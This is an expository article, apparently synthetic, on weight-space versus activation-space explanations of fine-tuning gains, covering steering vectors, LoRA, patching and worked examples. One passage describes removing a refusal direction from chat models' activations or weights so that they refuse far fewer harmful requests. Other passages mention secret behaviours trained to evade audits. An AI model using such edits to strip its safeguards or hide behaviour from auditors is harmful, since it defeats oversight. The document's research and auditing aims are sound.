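# Weight-Space and Activation-Space Explanations of a Fine-Tuning Improvement

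## Two ways to explain why a fine-tuned model does better

Fine-tuning means training a neural network that already works, such as a large language model, on additional examples so that it does some task better or behaves in some preferred way. This training changes the numbers stored in the network, which changes the numbers the network computes when it runs. An improvement can therefore be explained in terms of either the stored numbers or the computed ones. Both explanations can be true of the same model, but they are different claims, and an experiment that supports one may not test the other.

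A language model might answer 40 out of 100 arithmetic questions correctly before fine-tuning on worked examples and 80 afterward. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, the model after it is the fine-tuned model, and the 40-point difference is the gain.

### Weights, activations and the residual stream

A network's weights are the stored numbers that training sets, and they stay the same whatever a user types. Most of them are in matrices that multiply the vectors passing through the network. The weight change is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, written Δθ for the whole network and ΔW for a single matrix W.

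The numbers a model computes are called activations, and they differ from one question to the next. Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass a row of tokens (words or fragments of words) through a stack of layers. For each token, the transformer keeps a running vector, often several thousand numbers long. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back. Layers communicate only through this sum, so a vector that an experimenter adds to the stream reaches later layers just as a layer's output would.

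The activation shift is the fine-tuned model's activation minus the base model's at the same layer and token, when both models receive the same question. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this shift as the ideal target for imitating fine-tuning by editing activations, because adding it to the base model's hidden state produces the fine-tuned model's hidden state.

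Full fine-tuning may change every weight. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a popular alternative that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only an added term, so that a layer with input x computes W₀x + BAx. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. In GPT-3, where d is 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two can be enough. A square matrix of that width has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have 49,152 at r = 2. LoRA still changes the weights, because one can add BA to W₀ and store the sum.

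A steering vector is smaller still. An experimenter adds the same vector to the activations for every input while the model runs. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of change. Changing a matrix by ΔW adds ΔWh, which varies with the incoming activation h, to the output, whereas a steering vector adds a constant.

There are two common ways to get such a vector. The first is to average activation shifts over many inputs, which gives a mean-difference vector and tends to cancel whatever varies from prompt to prompt. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) averages first over the tokens of each prompt and then over prompts, so that long and short prompts count equally. The second is to optimise a vector so that the base model matches the fine-tuned model's outputs or gets a high reward on the task. This fitted vector need not resemble the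 average shift.

### Four claims about one gain

The claim that a weight change or a representation "explains" the rise from 40 to 80 can mean any of four things, each with its own test.

| Claim | Intervention | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. These weight changes cause the gain. | Weight patching: copy the named weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model. | The base model still scores about 40. |
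| 2. The gain passes through this activation. | Cross-model activation patching: run both models on each question and copy the named activation from the fine-tuned model into the base model. | The base model still scores about 40. |
| 3. This fixed vector is enough to produce the gain. | Steering: add the same vector to the base model on every question, without running the fine-tuned model. | The score stays near 40, or rises no more than it does with a random vector of the same length. |
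| 4. The vector still works elsewhere. | Keep the vector as it is and try it on new questions, on another task or in another model. | The improvement vanishes although fine-tuning itself still helps there. |

The claim about weights is informative only if "these" refers to part of the weight change. Copying the whole change into the base model produces the fine-tuned model, which proves nothing. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy small pieces, such as the weights of a single neuron or some of the weights of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens). They work on weights because a component can look decisive in activation space when it only collects or amplifies a signal from earlier layers. In the arithmetic case, copying a late layer's activations might reproduce the whole gain even though fine-tuning never changed that layer's weights.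 If copying one small piece of the weight change has no effect, that piece may still contribute to the gain, since several pieces may work only together.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why fine-tuned models did better at tracking objects. The base model, Llama-7B, was right 66% of the time when asked which object was in which of seven boxes. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although they had not been trained on the box task. Prakash and colleagues copied the outputs of one group of attention heads from a fine-tuned model into Llama-7B, and this alone raised it to the fine-tuned level. These heads fetch the correct object, so the copied outputs were largely the answer that the fine-tuned model had computed for each question. No constant vector could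 reproduce the gain, even though it passes entirely through these activations, because the correct object changes from question to question.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides an example of a refuted claim. Todd and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B which month falls a given number of months after another. The base model got 36.3% right, and a LoRA raised this to 71.9%. The LoRA also sharpened the circular patterns by which the model represents numbers. These sharper patterns seemed a likely cause of the better score, so the researchers copied just those patterns from the fine-tuned model into the base model, question by question. The score rose only to 37.3%, and copying a random subspace of the same size had the same negligible effect. Copying the 16 directions along which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain,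 so activations did carry the improvement, but not through the sharpened patterns. Oddly, a second LoRA, trained only to sharpen the patterns and never on the answers, reached 73.3%, but copying its sharpened patterns into the base model also failed to reproduce the gain.

The fixed-vector claim is stricter than the claim about activations, because the fine-tuned model no longer supplies anything. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze all the weights of several models and trained one steering vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, these vectors raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% for full fine-tuning. Constant vectors are therefore enough for most of the gain, but this doesn't show whether the fully fine-tuned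 model improves in the same way, because the vectors came from a separate training run.

A change to the weights or activations is sufficient if adding it to the base model produces the gain, and necessary if removing it from the fine-tuned model destroys the gain. All the interventions in the table test sufficiency, so a vector that passes may be only one of several ways to reach the same score. If the mean-difference vector does nothing, that refutes only the claim about that vector, because a fitted vector at the same layer might still succeed.

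### Recovered share

To compare interventions one needs a common scale. The recovered share is the part of the gain that an intervention on the base model achieves:

recovered share = (score with intervention − base score) / (fine-tuned score − base score)

If a steering vector raises the base model's score in the arithmetic case from 40 to 70, its share of the improvement is (70 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 30/40, or 75%. Dividing 70 by 80 would give 87.5%, which overstates the vector's effect because the base model would get 50% on that measure without the vector.

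The choice of denominator matters in published work as well. Prakash and colleagues report that the attention heads responsible for box-tracking in Llama-7B, operating alone inside one of the arithmetic-tuned models, keep 89% of that model's accuracy (73% correct against 82%). This is good evidence that the same circuit is responsible for most of the performance in both models. But the base model already scored 66%, so the circuit covers 7 of the 16 points gained, a little under half. An explanation of the improvement should use this smaller share, because the 89% includes accuracy the base model already had.

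On the recovered-share scale, the sharpened number patterns of Todd and colleagues recover about 3% and the GSM8K vectors of Sinii and colleagues about 92%. The share falls below zero when an intervention does harm, and it can also exceed 100%. Sinii and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K and tested it on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The base model scored 1.5%, full fine-tuning 40.8% and the vectors 48.7%, a share of 120%. They attribute the excess to the constraint of training so few parameters. A share above 100% suggests that the vector is doing something other than copying the fine-tuned model.

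A share is nearly useless when the gain is small. If fine-tuning gains two points on a 100-question test, a single lucky answer moves the share by 50 percentage points. Models with the same score can also behave differently. The 30 extra questions that the steered model gets right may not be among the 40 that fine-tuning fixed, so it helps to compare the answers one by one.

### What makes a representation portable

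A gain has a portable representation if someone can extract a vector or a small subspace (a few directions instead of one) once, then apply it by a fixed rule to obtain the gain without changing the base model's weights or running the fine-tuned model. The rule specifies the layer, the tokens and the strength. For a subspace, it must also determine how far to move along each direction, using only what the base model itself has computed. Cross-model activation patching is not portable in this sense, however high its score, because it requires running the fine-tuned model on every question.

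The rule has to stay simple, or the definition loses its point. Adila and colleagues train small functions that compute a different addition for each activation, and on average they come within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% of the parameters. They call this steering, but the gain comes from a newly trained computation, which one could fairly describe as a weight change in another place.

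Portability comes in degrees. The weakest is portability across inputs, where the vector helps on new questions of the same kind. Even this depends on how much the new questions differ from the training questions. Todd and colleagues trained their LoRA on months questions in which the starting month's number and the offset add up to at most 24, and tested it on sums up to 96. Most of the improvement was within the training range and the next twelve sums. Fine-tuning itself improves little at a sum of 90, so a vector that did nothing there would miss little of the gain. The fair comparison is always with what fine-tuning achieves on the same inputs.

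A stricter requirement is portability across tasks, meaning that a vector obtained on one task should help on another. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the vectors that Sinii and colleagues trained on GSM8K raised the MATH score from 28.7% to 61.8%, about 89% of the gain from full fine-tuning on GSM8K, which raised it to 66.0%. The two tasks are fairly similar, since both consist of mathematics problems, so we can't tell from this result how the same vectors would affect performance in translation or law.

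Portability across models means that a vector from one network works in another. A vector of 4,096 numbers cannot be added to a residual stream of another width, so Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, moved vectors only between models of the same family, width and depth. Their scale sets the receiving model's own trained vectors at 1.0 and no vectors at 0, so it is not quite the recovered share. Vectors from the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.94 in the version tuned to follow instructions. But transfer can fail even between closely related models. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored −0.34 in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, which means the model did worse with them than with no vectors.

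### Why the choice of explanation matters

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists evaluating, predicting and controlling behaviour as the purposes of this research. Which explanation a researcher wants depends on which of these they are trying to do.

An auditor often has both the base model and the fine-tuned one but not the fine-tuning data. Comparing the two models is useful because ordinary tests may miss hidden objectives and rare unwanted behaviour (*Diff Mining*, 2026). The weights contain everything that training changed, including behaviour that no test question triggers, but they are hard to interpret. Activations are easier to interpret, but they show only what the auditor's chosen text elicits. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026)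 trained secret behaviours into models, then compared both the weights and the activations of those models. Each method missed changes that the other caught when the training was designed to evade it.

A fixed-vector explanation is more useful for predicting how the fine-tuned model will behave on untested questions. If the arithmetic model improves because fine-tuning adds roughly the same vector on every input, an analyst can predict that the vector will also be present on a poem or a legal query, where it may be useless or harmful. If the gain passes through an activation whose content depends on the question, the analyst has to run the fine-tuned model to find out what it does. Knowing which weights changed does not help much either, until someone works out how they affect a new input.

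Developers can also remove an unwanted effect by restoring old weights or by subtracting a vector from the activations as the model runs. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives reason to doubt that checking the weights is as good as checking the activations. The researchers built a steering effect into a model's weights, trained the model further, and found that the effect could weaken. The later training reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, and no more than 2% in any run. Across 20 runs, the amount reversed did not correlate significantly with how far the old behaviour returned, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. A developer who inspected only the edited weights would have found the edit almost intact and wrongly concluded that the behaviour was still under control.

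## What a weight change does to activations

When a transformer multiplies a vector of activations by a single weight matrix, changing the matrix shifts the output by exactly the weight change times that vector. The shift is harder to calculate when the change passes through several layers, because later layers receive altered inputs and process them nonlinearly.

### One linear layer

A linear layer takes an input vector z and outputs Wz + c. Here W is a matrix of weights and c is the bias, a stored vector that the layer adds whatever the input is. Many layers have no bias, in which case c is zero. If fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW and the input stays the same, the output changes by

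shift = (W + ΔW)z − Wz = ΔWz

This shift depends on z, so in general no fixed vector can reproduce it. To find the part that a fixed vector can reproduce, let μ be the average input over some set of data and write z as μ + (z − μ). Then

ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, while ΔW(z − μ) varies with the input and averages to zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, use this split to measure how much of what fine-tuning adds is constant. They also prove that this is the only way to split ΔWz into a constant and a term that averages to zero. Averaging any such split leaves only the constant, and the average of ΔWz is ΔWμ, so the constant must be ΔWμ.

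The squared lengths of the two parts add up too:

average of |ΔWz|² = |ΔWμ|² + average of |ΔW(z − μ)|²

The cross term drops out because z − μ averages to zero, so the constant part accounts for a well-defined fraction of the average squared shift. Gröger and colleagues call this fraction the constant part's share of the energy.

Both parts depend on μ, which is a property of the data, so the same ΔW has a different constant part on legal questions than on arithmetic. Even for one set of prompts, the constant part depends on which tokens are used to compute μ. Gröger and colleagues kept only the constant part of trained LoRAs and tested them on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. This preserved 85% of the gain when they computed μ from the last token of each prompt, and 70% when they averaged over all the prompt's tokens.

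Xu and colleagues describe weight changes and steering vectors with one formula. In their account, each of these edits changes Wz + c to (W + m₁ΔW)z + (c + m₂Δc), where m₁ and m₂ set the strength. This adds m₁ΔWz + m₂Δc to the activation. Fine-tuning a layer may use both terms, while LoRA uses only the ΔW term. A steering vector uses only the Δc term, so it can match ΔWμ but not ΔW(z − μ).

If the vector has to be constant, ΔWμ is the closest one to the true shifts. For any candidate v,

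average of |ΔWz − v|² = average of |ΔWz − ΔWμ|² + |ΔWμ − v|²

and v appears only in the last term, which is zero when v = ΔWμ. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the same least-squares argument when they convert LoRAs into steering vectors, and *Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) also proposes the average shift as a candidate. The argument is about distance between activations, though, and a vector can be closest in that sense without giving the best score.

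### One direction, varying amounts

The simplest weight change is a matrix of rank one, ΔW = baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. Multiplying it by an input gives

ΔWz = b(aᵀz)

The dot product aᵀz is a single number, so every shift lies along the fixed direction b, and the input determines only the shift's size and sign. A LoRA of rank r is a sum of r such terms, so its shifts stay within a subspace of at most r dimensions.

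A rank-one change shifts activations along a fixed direction, but the amount, aᵀz, can vary with the input. If aᵀz is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the other half, the mean shift is zero, so adding the mean-difference vector has no effect. If aᵀz is instead 11 for half the inputs and 9 for the rest, the constant part accounts for 100/101 of the squared shift, or about 99%. For any rank-one change, the constant part's share is the squared mean of aᵀz divided by the mean of (aᵀz)².

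A large share may therefore reflect the inputs more than the training. When the activations entering a layer have a large component in common, almost any matrix sends them in similar directions. A control by Gröger and colleagues supports this. They measured the cosine between each input's shift and the mean shift, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Across their 17 tasks, it averaged 0.91 for trained LoRAs and 0.84 for LoRAs with random weights. So if fine-tuning moves all inputs in nearly the same direction, that is only weak evidence that training discovered a useful direction. Adding the vector and measuring the score gives better evidence.

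One could also add b(aᵀz) to the base model's activations as it runs, which reproduces the shift exactly at a single layer. But a and b are the weight change, written as two vectors instead of a matrix.

### A worked example

Let b = (0, 2) and a = (1, 0.5), so ΔW has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1). For the inputs z = (3, 0), (2, 2) and (1, −2), the dot products aᵀz are 3, 3 and 0. Multiplying b by each gives the shifts (0, 6), (0, 6) and (0, 0).

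The mean input μ is (2, 0), and the mean shift ΔWμ is (0, 4), which has squared length 16. The average squared length of the shifts is (36 + 36 + 0)/3 = 24, so the constant part accounts for two thirds of that average. Subtracting the mean shift leaves (0, 2), (0, 2) and (0, −4) for the three inputs. These add up to zero, as deviations from a mean always do.

Suppose a test requires the second output coordinate to be at least 5 on the first two inputs and at most 1 on the third. The base model outputs 0 in that coordinate on all three inputs, so it passes only on the third, while the fine-tuned model passes on all three. The table gives the second output coordinate under each intervention.

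| Input | Required | Base | Fine-tuned | Base + mean vector (0, 4) | Base + constant (0, 6) | Base + input-dependent part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | at least 5 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | at least 5 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| (1, −2) | at most 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −4 |
| Passed | | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Recovered share | | 0% | 100% | −50% | 50% | 0% |

The mean vector gets all three inputs wrong. It is too short to lift the first two over their threshold, and it pushes the third, which the base model had right, out of range. Its recovered share is (0 − 1)/(3 − 1) = −50%, even though it accounts for two thirds of the squared shift. The constant (0, 6) recovers (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 50%, although it approximates the true shifts less well, with an average squared error of 12 against 8 for the mean. A vector optimised for the score would have a second coordinate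 of at least 5 and get the third input wrong. No constant can do better, because the first two inputs need a second coordinate of at least 5 and the third needs one of at most 1.

The shares of the improvement that each part recovers do not add up either. The constant part alone recovers −50% and the input-dependent part alone recovers nothing, but together they recover 100%, because passing depends on a threshold. If the third input never occurred in the data, the mean shift would be (0, 6) and the same weight change would act exactly like a steering vector.

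Trained models show a milder version of the gap between squared shift and score. Gröger and colleagues trained 18 language models on traits such as answering in French or in the persona of a pirate, and on simple transformations such as repeating the input. They used both rank-8 LoRAs and weight changes with no limit on rank. The constant part held 90% of the energy of what the LoRAs added and 95% for the unrestricted changes. But when they kept only the constant part, the unrestricted changes retained just 69% of their gain on the traits, compared with 87% for the LoRAs. An energy share can therefore suggest that a fixed vector is worth trying, but the vector still has to be tested.

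### Several layers

In a deeper layer the input has usually changed as well. Suppose the layer receives z in the base model and z + δ in the fine-tuned model, where δ is the shift that earlier layers produced. Then its output changes by

(W + ΔW)(z + δ) − Wz = ΔWz + Wδ + ΔWδ

Only ΔWz comes from this layer's own weight change acting on the original input. Wδ is the upstream shift multiplied by the old weights, and it appears even if fine-tuning did not change this layer.

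The last term, ΔWδ, is nonzero only if both the upstream weights and this layer's weights changed, and sometimes it is the whole effect. Suppose fine-tuning makes an early layer write to a coordinate that is always zero in the base model. Suppose also that a later layer's old weights ignore that coordinate, and its weight change acts only on that coordinate. Then ΔWz and Wδ are both zero. Copying either layer's change alone into the base model doesn't change the later layer's output, but copying both reproduces the full shift.

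Real transformers also apply nonlinear functions between the matrices. Each layer, or block, has an attention part followed by an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Gröger and colleagues trace a change to the attention weights through one block. The block's output shifts by the change in attention's output plus the resulting change in the MLP's output. Even if the change in attention's output is the same for every input, the resulting change in the MLP's output usually varies between inputs.

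The nonlinearity can also help a steering vector. In the worked example, the test was applied directly to the layer's output, which is why no constant could recover more than half the gain. Suppose instead that the base layer copies the first input coordinate to its output, and that the test is applied to a later unit that computes max(0, 5h₁ + h₂ − 11) from the two output coordinates h₁ and h₂. In the base model, this unit gives 4, 0 and 0 for the three inputs, so again only the third passes. Adding the constant (0, 6) to the layer's output changes these values to 10, 5 and 0, and all three pass. The vector is the same for every input, but the third input's first coordinate is small enough that the unit's output stays at zero.

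Gröger and colleagues state as a general lemma that adding a small multiple of a vector v to an activation h changes a later quantity G(h) by that multiple of J(h)v, where J(h) is the matrix of G's rates of change at h. Since J depends on h, the same v can affect two inputs differently. A fixed vector can therefore improve performance on questions with different answers if the base model can already do the part of the computation that varies from question to question.

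A small weight change doesn't necessarily have a small or easily located effect on activations, as *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) explains. To first order, the shift at a given point is a product of the vector entering the changed matrix, ΔW, and the response of everything downstream. The downstream response can carry a change from minor directions of the weight matrix into the main directions of the activations. So the size of ΔW and its position relative to the old weights don't by themselves determine where in activation space the shift ends up.

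For whole blocks, researchers usually replace the exact shift with its first-order approximation. Adila and colleagues warn that their approximation may be inaccurate when the changes are large.

### Activations do not determine the weight change

At a single layer, ΔW gives the shift for every possible input. Recovering ΔW from observed shifts is harder, but it is possible in the worked example because the inputs (3, 0) and (2, 2) span the plane. The shift of (3, 0) gives the first column of ΔW, (0, 2), and the shift of (2, 2) then gives the second, (0, 1).

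If the layer has a third input coordinate that is zero in all the data, the inputs become (3, 0, 0), (2, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), and ΔW gains a third column. Every observed input multiplies that column by zero, so the recorded activations are the same whether the column is (0, 0), (0, 10) or anything else. On a new input, (1, −2, 1), the column (0, 0) gives a shift of (0, 0), and the model passes the test, which has an upper limit of 1. The column (0, 10) gives a shift of (0, 10), and the model fails.

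Activations can fail to determine ΔW even without a dead coordinate. If N is any matrix with Nz = 0 for every observed input z, then ΔW and ΔW + N produce identical shifts on the data. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) proves a similar result for individual neurons of the kind it studies. When all inputs lie in a subspace, two sets of weights give a neuron the same summed input if and only if their difference has no effect within that subspace. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, activations recorded at 1,000 tokens leave ΔW unconstrained along at least 3,096 input directions. More data shrinks this number, but directions along which the inputs vary only slightly remain a problem, because a little measurement noise then allows very different columns of ΔW to fit the data.

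An analyst can still choose the smallest ΔW that fits the recordings, which in the example sets the third column to zero. This choice is a convention, and the ΔW that training produced may be different. If fine-tuning had taught the model to react to a rare phrase, and only that phrase activated the third coordinate, the smallest ΔW would omit the reaction.

With several layers, you also can't tell from the final shift alone which weights caused it. A shift at the second layer's output can come from ΔWz, when only that layer's weights change, or from Wδ, when only earlier weights change.

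### Edits with an exact equivalent

Two common activation edits are exactly equivalent to changing stored parameters. The first is adding a constant vector. As Xu and colleagues point out, steering a layer's output by v is the same as adding v to its bias, since (Wz + c) + v = Wz + (c + v). *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* says that a constant offset cannot be absorbed into the weights, which is consistent with this equivalence if "weights" means the matrix W and not the bias. Any matrix sends the zero vector to zero, so no ΔW can add the same nonzero vector for every possible input. Over a limited set of inputs, a ΔW can come close, as LoRA often does when the inputs have a large average.

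The bias has to be in the right place, and many models have none there. Of the 18 models that Gröger and colleagues studied, 13 have no biases at all. The other five have them only on the matrices that produce attention's queries, keys and values. Queries and keys determine how much each token draws on the others, and values are what it receives. Changing the query bias alters these proportions differently for each input. Changing the value bias adds the same vector to every value, and because each token receives a weighted average of values whose weights sum to one, this adds one fixed vector to attention's output. But the MLP comes after attention, and its response to that vector depends on the input.

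Gröger and colleagues prove that no change to a block's attention parameters can add the same nonzero vector to the block's output for every input. They consider what happens as the residual stream is scaled up without limit. Attention receives a normalised version of the stream, so its output doesn't change, while its contribution to the MLP's input becomes negligible. The MLP's response to the parameter change therefore vanishes, and attention must supply the entire constant vector. At ordinary scales, adding that vector to the MLP's input must then leave the MLP's output unchanged. If this holds for every possible input, the MLP must give the same output for all of them. The proof covers the block design of 16 of the 18 models. It considers all nonzero vectors as inputs, including many that no prompt would produce, so an attention change could still be nearly constant on real text.

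To store a steering vector exactly, one therefore adds a new bias at the end of the block. That bias acts on every token, so it cannot reproduce a vector that an experimenter applies only to certain tokens.

The other exact case is removing a direction from the residual stream. For a unit vector r, the edit replaces each activation h with h − r(rᵀh), which removes only the component along r. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this at every layer and token of 13 chat models. For r, they used the direction of the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests.

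Arditi and colleagues then showed that the same result follows from editing every matrix that writes to the stream, replacing W with W − r(rᵀW). Suppose the stream has no component along r when it reaches such a matrix. The matrix adds Wt, where t is its input. Removing r from the sum leaves the old stream unchanged and turns Wt into (W − rrᵀW)t, which is what the edited matrix would have added. This argument applies first to the matrix that produces each token's initial vector, then to the attention and MLP outputs of each layer in turn. Any biases that write to the stream must be edited in the same way. The two models then compute the same residual stream for every input, so they could apply their measurements of one model to the other. No behavioural test could show whether the weights or the activations are the proper explanation.

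The weight change here is −r(rᵀW), a rank-one matrix with b = −r and aᵀ = rᵀW. The amount removed depends on the input, so removing a direction is different from subtracting a constant steering vector. If two activations are (1, 6) and (1, 0), removing the second coordinate gives (1, 0) both times. Subtracting (0, 6) gives (1, 0) and (1, −6), which leaves the second activation further from zero in that coordinate.

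Partially removing a direction from the weights is not equivalent to partially removing it from the stream after each matrix. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* also scales the weight edit, so that each matrix keeps some of what it writes along the direction, or writes more of it. If two successive matrices each write half as much along r, the stream ends up with half of both contributions. If an experimenter instead halves the stream's component along r after each matrix, the first contribution is halved twice and only a quarter of it remains. Full removal avoids this discrepancy because repeating it leaves the component at zero.

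## Converting weight changes into activation changes and back

Methods for converting between weight changes and activation changes across a whole transformer block use approximations that are accurate when the changes are small. Researchers have used these methods to turn LoRAs into steering vectors and steering vectors into weight changes, with mixed success.

### Small changes inside a gated MLP

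Adila and colleagues start with the gated MLP, the kind in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. It multiplies its input h by two matrices, W_g and W_u, and combines the results into a vector m of hidden values. A third matrix, W_d, turns m into the output:

m = φ(W_g h) ⊙ (W_u h)

output = W_d m

Here φ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Where an entry of φ(W_g h) is near zero, it blocks the corresponding entry of W_u h, which is why people call φ(W_g h) a gate.

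Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector Δh to the input. Write a_g for W_g h, a_u for W_u h and φ′ for the slope of φ. To first order, which means ignoring terms that shrink with the square of the change, the output changes by

W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (W_gΔh) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (W_uΔh)]

If fine-tuning instead makes small changes to the three matrices, the output changes by

(ΔW_d)m + W_d[φ′(a_g) ⊙ a_u ⊙ (ΔW_g h) + φ(a_g) ⊙ (ΔW_u h)]

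The brackets have the same form, and they are equal if W_gΔh = ΔW_g h and W_uΔh = ΔW_u h. The term (ΔW_d)m has no counterpart in the steering formula, because adding Δh to the input doesn't change W_d, the matrix that maps the MLP's hidden values to its output.

An MLP with a single input x, weights w_g, w_u and w_d all equal to 1, and φ(a) = max(0, a) outputs x² when x is positive, so an input of 2 gives 4. Adding 0.1 to the input gives 4.41, and so does keeping the input at 2 and raising both w_g and w_u to 1.05. The first-order formulas predict 4.4 in both cases. Raising only w_d to 1.05 gives 4.2, and the extra 0.2 is the term (ΔW_d)m.

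Steering the input can often imitate this term too. Adding 0.05 to the input also gives about 4.2. But if w_d is zero in the base model, the output stays zero no matter what is added to the input. Raising w_d to 0.5 gives an output of 2.

The approximation gets worse as the changes grow. Adding 2 to the input in the original example gives 16, but the formula predicts 12. Subtracting 3 closes the gate and gives 0, but the formula predicts −8.

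### Where to make the addition

Adding a vector after the MLP changes the MLP's output directly, so it can account for (ΔW_d)m. Adila and colleagues argue for adding the vector after the whole block instead, where the residual stream contains the block's input, attention's output and the MLP's output. In a small Llama model, they found that the MLP's output was 40–70% as large as the block's output. They infer that steering directly after the MLP covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning. This doesn't follow, because they measured how large the outputs are, not how much fine-tuning changes them.

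Their better argument is that where an addition is made limits what it can depend on. They use adapters, small trained functions that take the activation at one place as input and compute a vector to add there. In the example with w_d = 0, suppose the block adds the MLP's output to x. If fine-tuning raises w_d to 0.5, the block's output changes from x to x + 0.5x², so the required addition is 2 when x = 2 and 4.5 when x = 3. An adapter directly after the MLP gets zero as input in both cases and has to add the same number, whereas an adapter after the block gets 2 and 3 and can add different amounts.

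In this design, adding a fixed vector to the MLP's output produces the same sum as adding it later, to the block's output. The argument for the later site therefore applies only to additions that vary with the input.

Even for adapters, the later site isn't always better. If the MLP's output happened to be −x, the block's output would be zero and an adapter there would have nothing to read. Adila and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear adapters, which multiply what they read by a matrix. When a linear adapter after the block imitates one directly after the MLP, its smallest possible relative squared error is

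Σᵢ σᵢ² sin²θᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ²

Each σᵢ is the strength of one pattern, across the data, in the additions the adapter must imitate. The angle θᵢ measures how far that pattern is from the patterns a linear map can compute from the block's output. The error is 0 if the block's output preserves every pattern and 1 if it preserves none.

### Functions that only one kind of change can express

Adila and colleagues also prove that fine-tuning and steering can express different functions. Their Proposition 4.1 concerns a simplified block that computes x + W₂F(x), where F(x) is the MLP's vector of hidden values. Fine-tuning changes W₂ but leaves the x term unchanged. Steering here multiplies the block's whole output by a matrix, so it can't treat x and F(x) separately. Fine-tuning and steering together can produce almost any linear combination of x and F(x).

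As a scalar example, let W₂ = 1 and F(x) = max(0, x). The base block then outputs 2 for an input of 1 and −1 for an input of −1.

| Wanted outputs for x = 1 and x = −1 | Fine-tuning: x + αF(x) | Steering: β(x + F(x)) | Both: γ₁x + γ₂F(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and −1 | α = 2 | impossible | γ₁ = 1, γ₂ = 2 |
| 4 and −2 | impossible | β = 2 | γ₁ = 2, γ₂ = 2 |
| 3 and −2 | impossible | impossible | γ₁ = 2, γ₂ = 1 |

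Adding a fixed vector can't produce any of these rows, because it moves both outputs by the same amount. They stay 3 apart, but the wanted outputs are 4, 6 and 5 apart.

The limit on fine-tuning assumes that F stays fixed, but real fine-tuning changes F. An MLP with a second hidden unit computing max(0, −x) could also change the x term, since x = max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The proposition is therefore more informative about steering at one site than about fine-tuning in general.

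### How well the adapters perform

Adila and colleagues put an adapter after every block. Each adapter compresses the activation to eight numbers and expands these into a vector, which it adds to the activation. On average across six reasoning and comprehension tasks, the adapters came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning. They did better than LoRA on the two smallest models, but not on Qwen3-4B, where LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning.

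The adapters' success does not show that a fixed vector is enough, because what they add varies with the input. Adila and colleagues also trained the adapters on the tasks themselves rather than converting an existing weight change.

Fixed vectors trained for comparison scored 1.7–4.7 points below full fine-tuning on average, depending on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors scored 86.6% on Winogrande, a commonsense test, against 86.4% for full fine-tuning. On ListOps, where the model evaluates nested expressions, Qwen3-4B scored 11.8 points below full fine-tuning with the vectors and 3.1 points below with the adapters. These comparisons don't include the base models' scores, so we can't calculate what share of the fine-tuning improvement was recovered.

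In a reinforcement-learning experiment that reports the base score, LoRA raised a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 10.2% to 81.5% on GSM8K. Linear adapters raised it to 84.3%, which is 104% of LoRA's gain.

Linear adapters also did about as well as nonlinear ones on Qwen3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters. Adila and colleagues take this as support for their first-order analysis. The result suggests that the required addition is roughly a linear function of the activation, but doesn't measure the terms the expansions leave out.

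### From a LoRA to a steering vector

Kunda and colleagues start with an existing LoRA and multiply its weight change ΔW by a factor s in every matrix it changes, so that s = 0 gives the base model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. For each input, they differentiate the hidden state at a chosen layer with respect to s, at s = 0. This gives the direction and rate at which the state begins to change as s increases from 0. They average these derivatives over many prompts to get a steering vector, then add s times that vector to the base model's activations. With several LoRAs, each has its own s and steering vector, and they add the vectors together.

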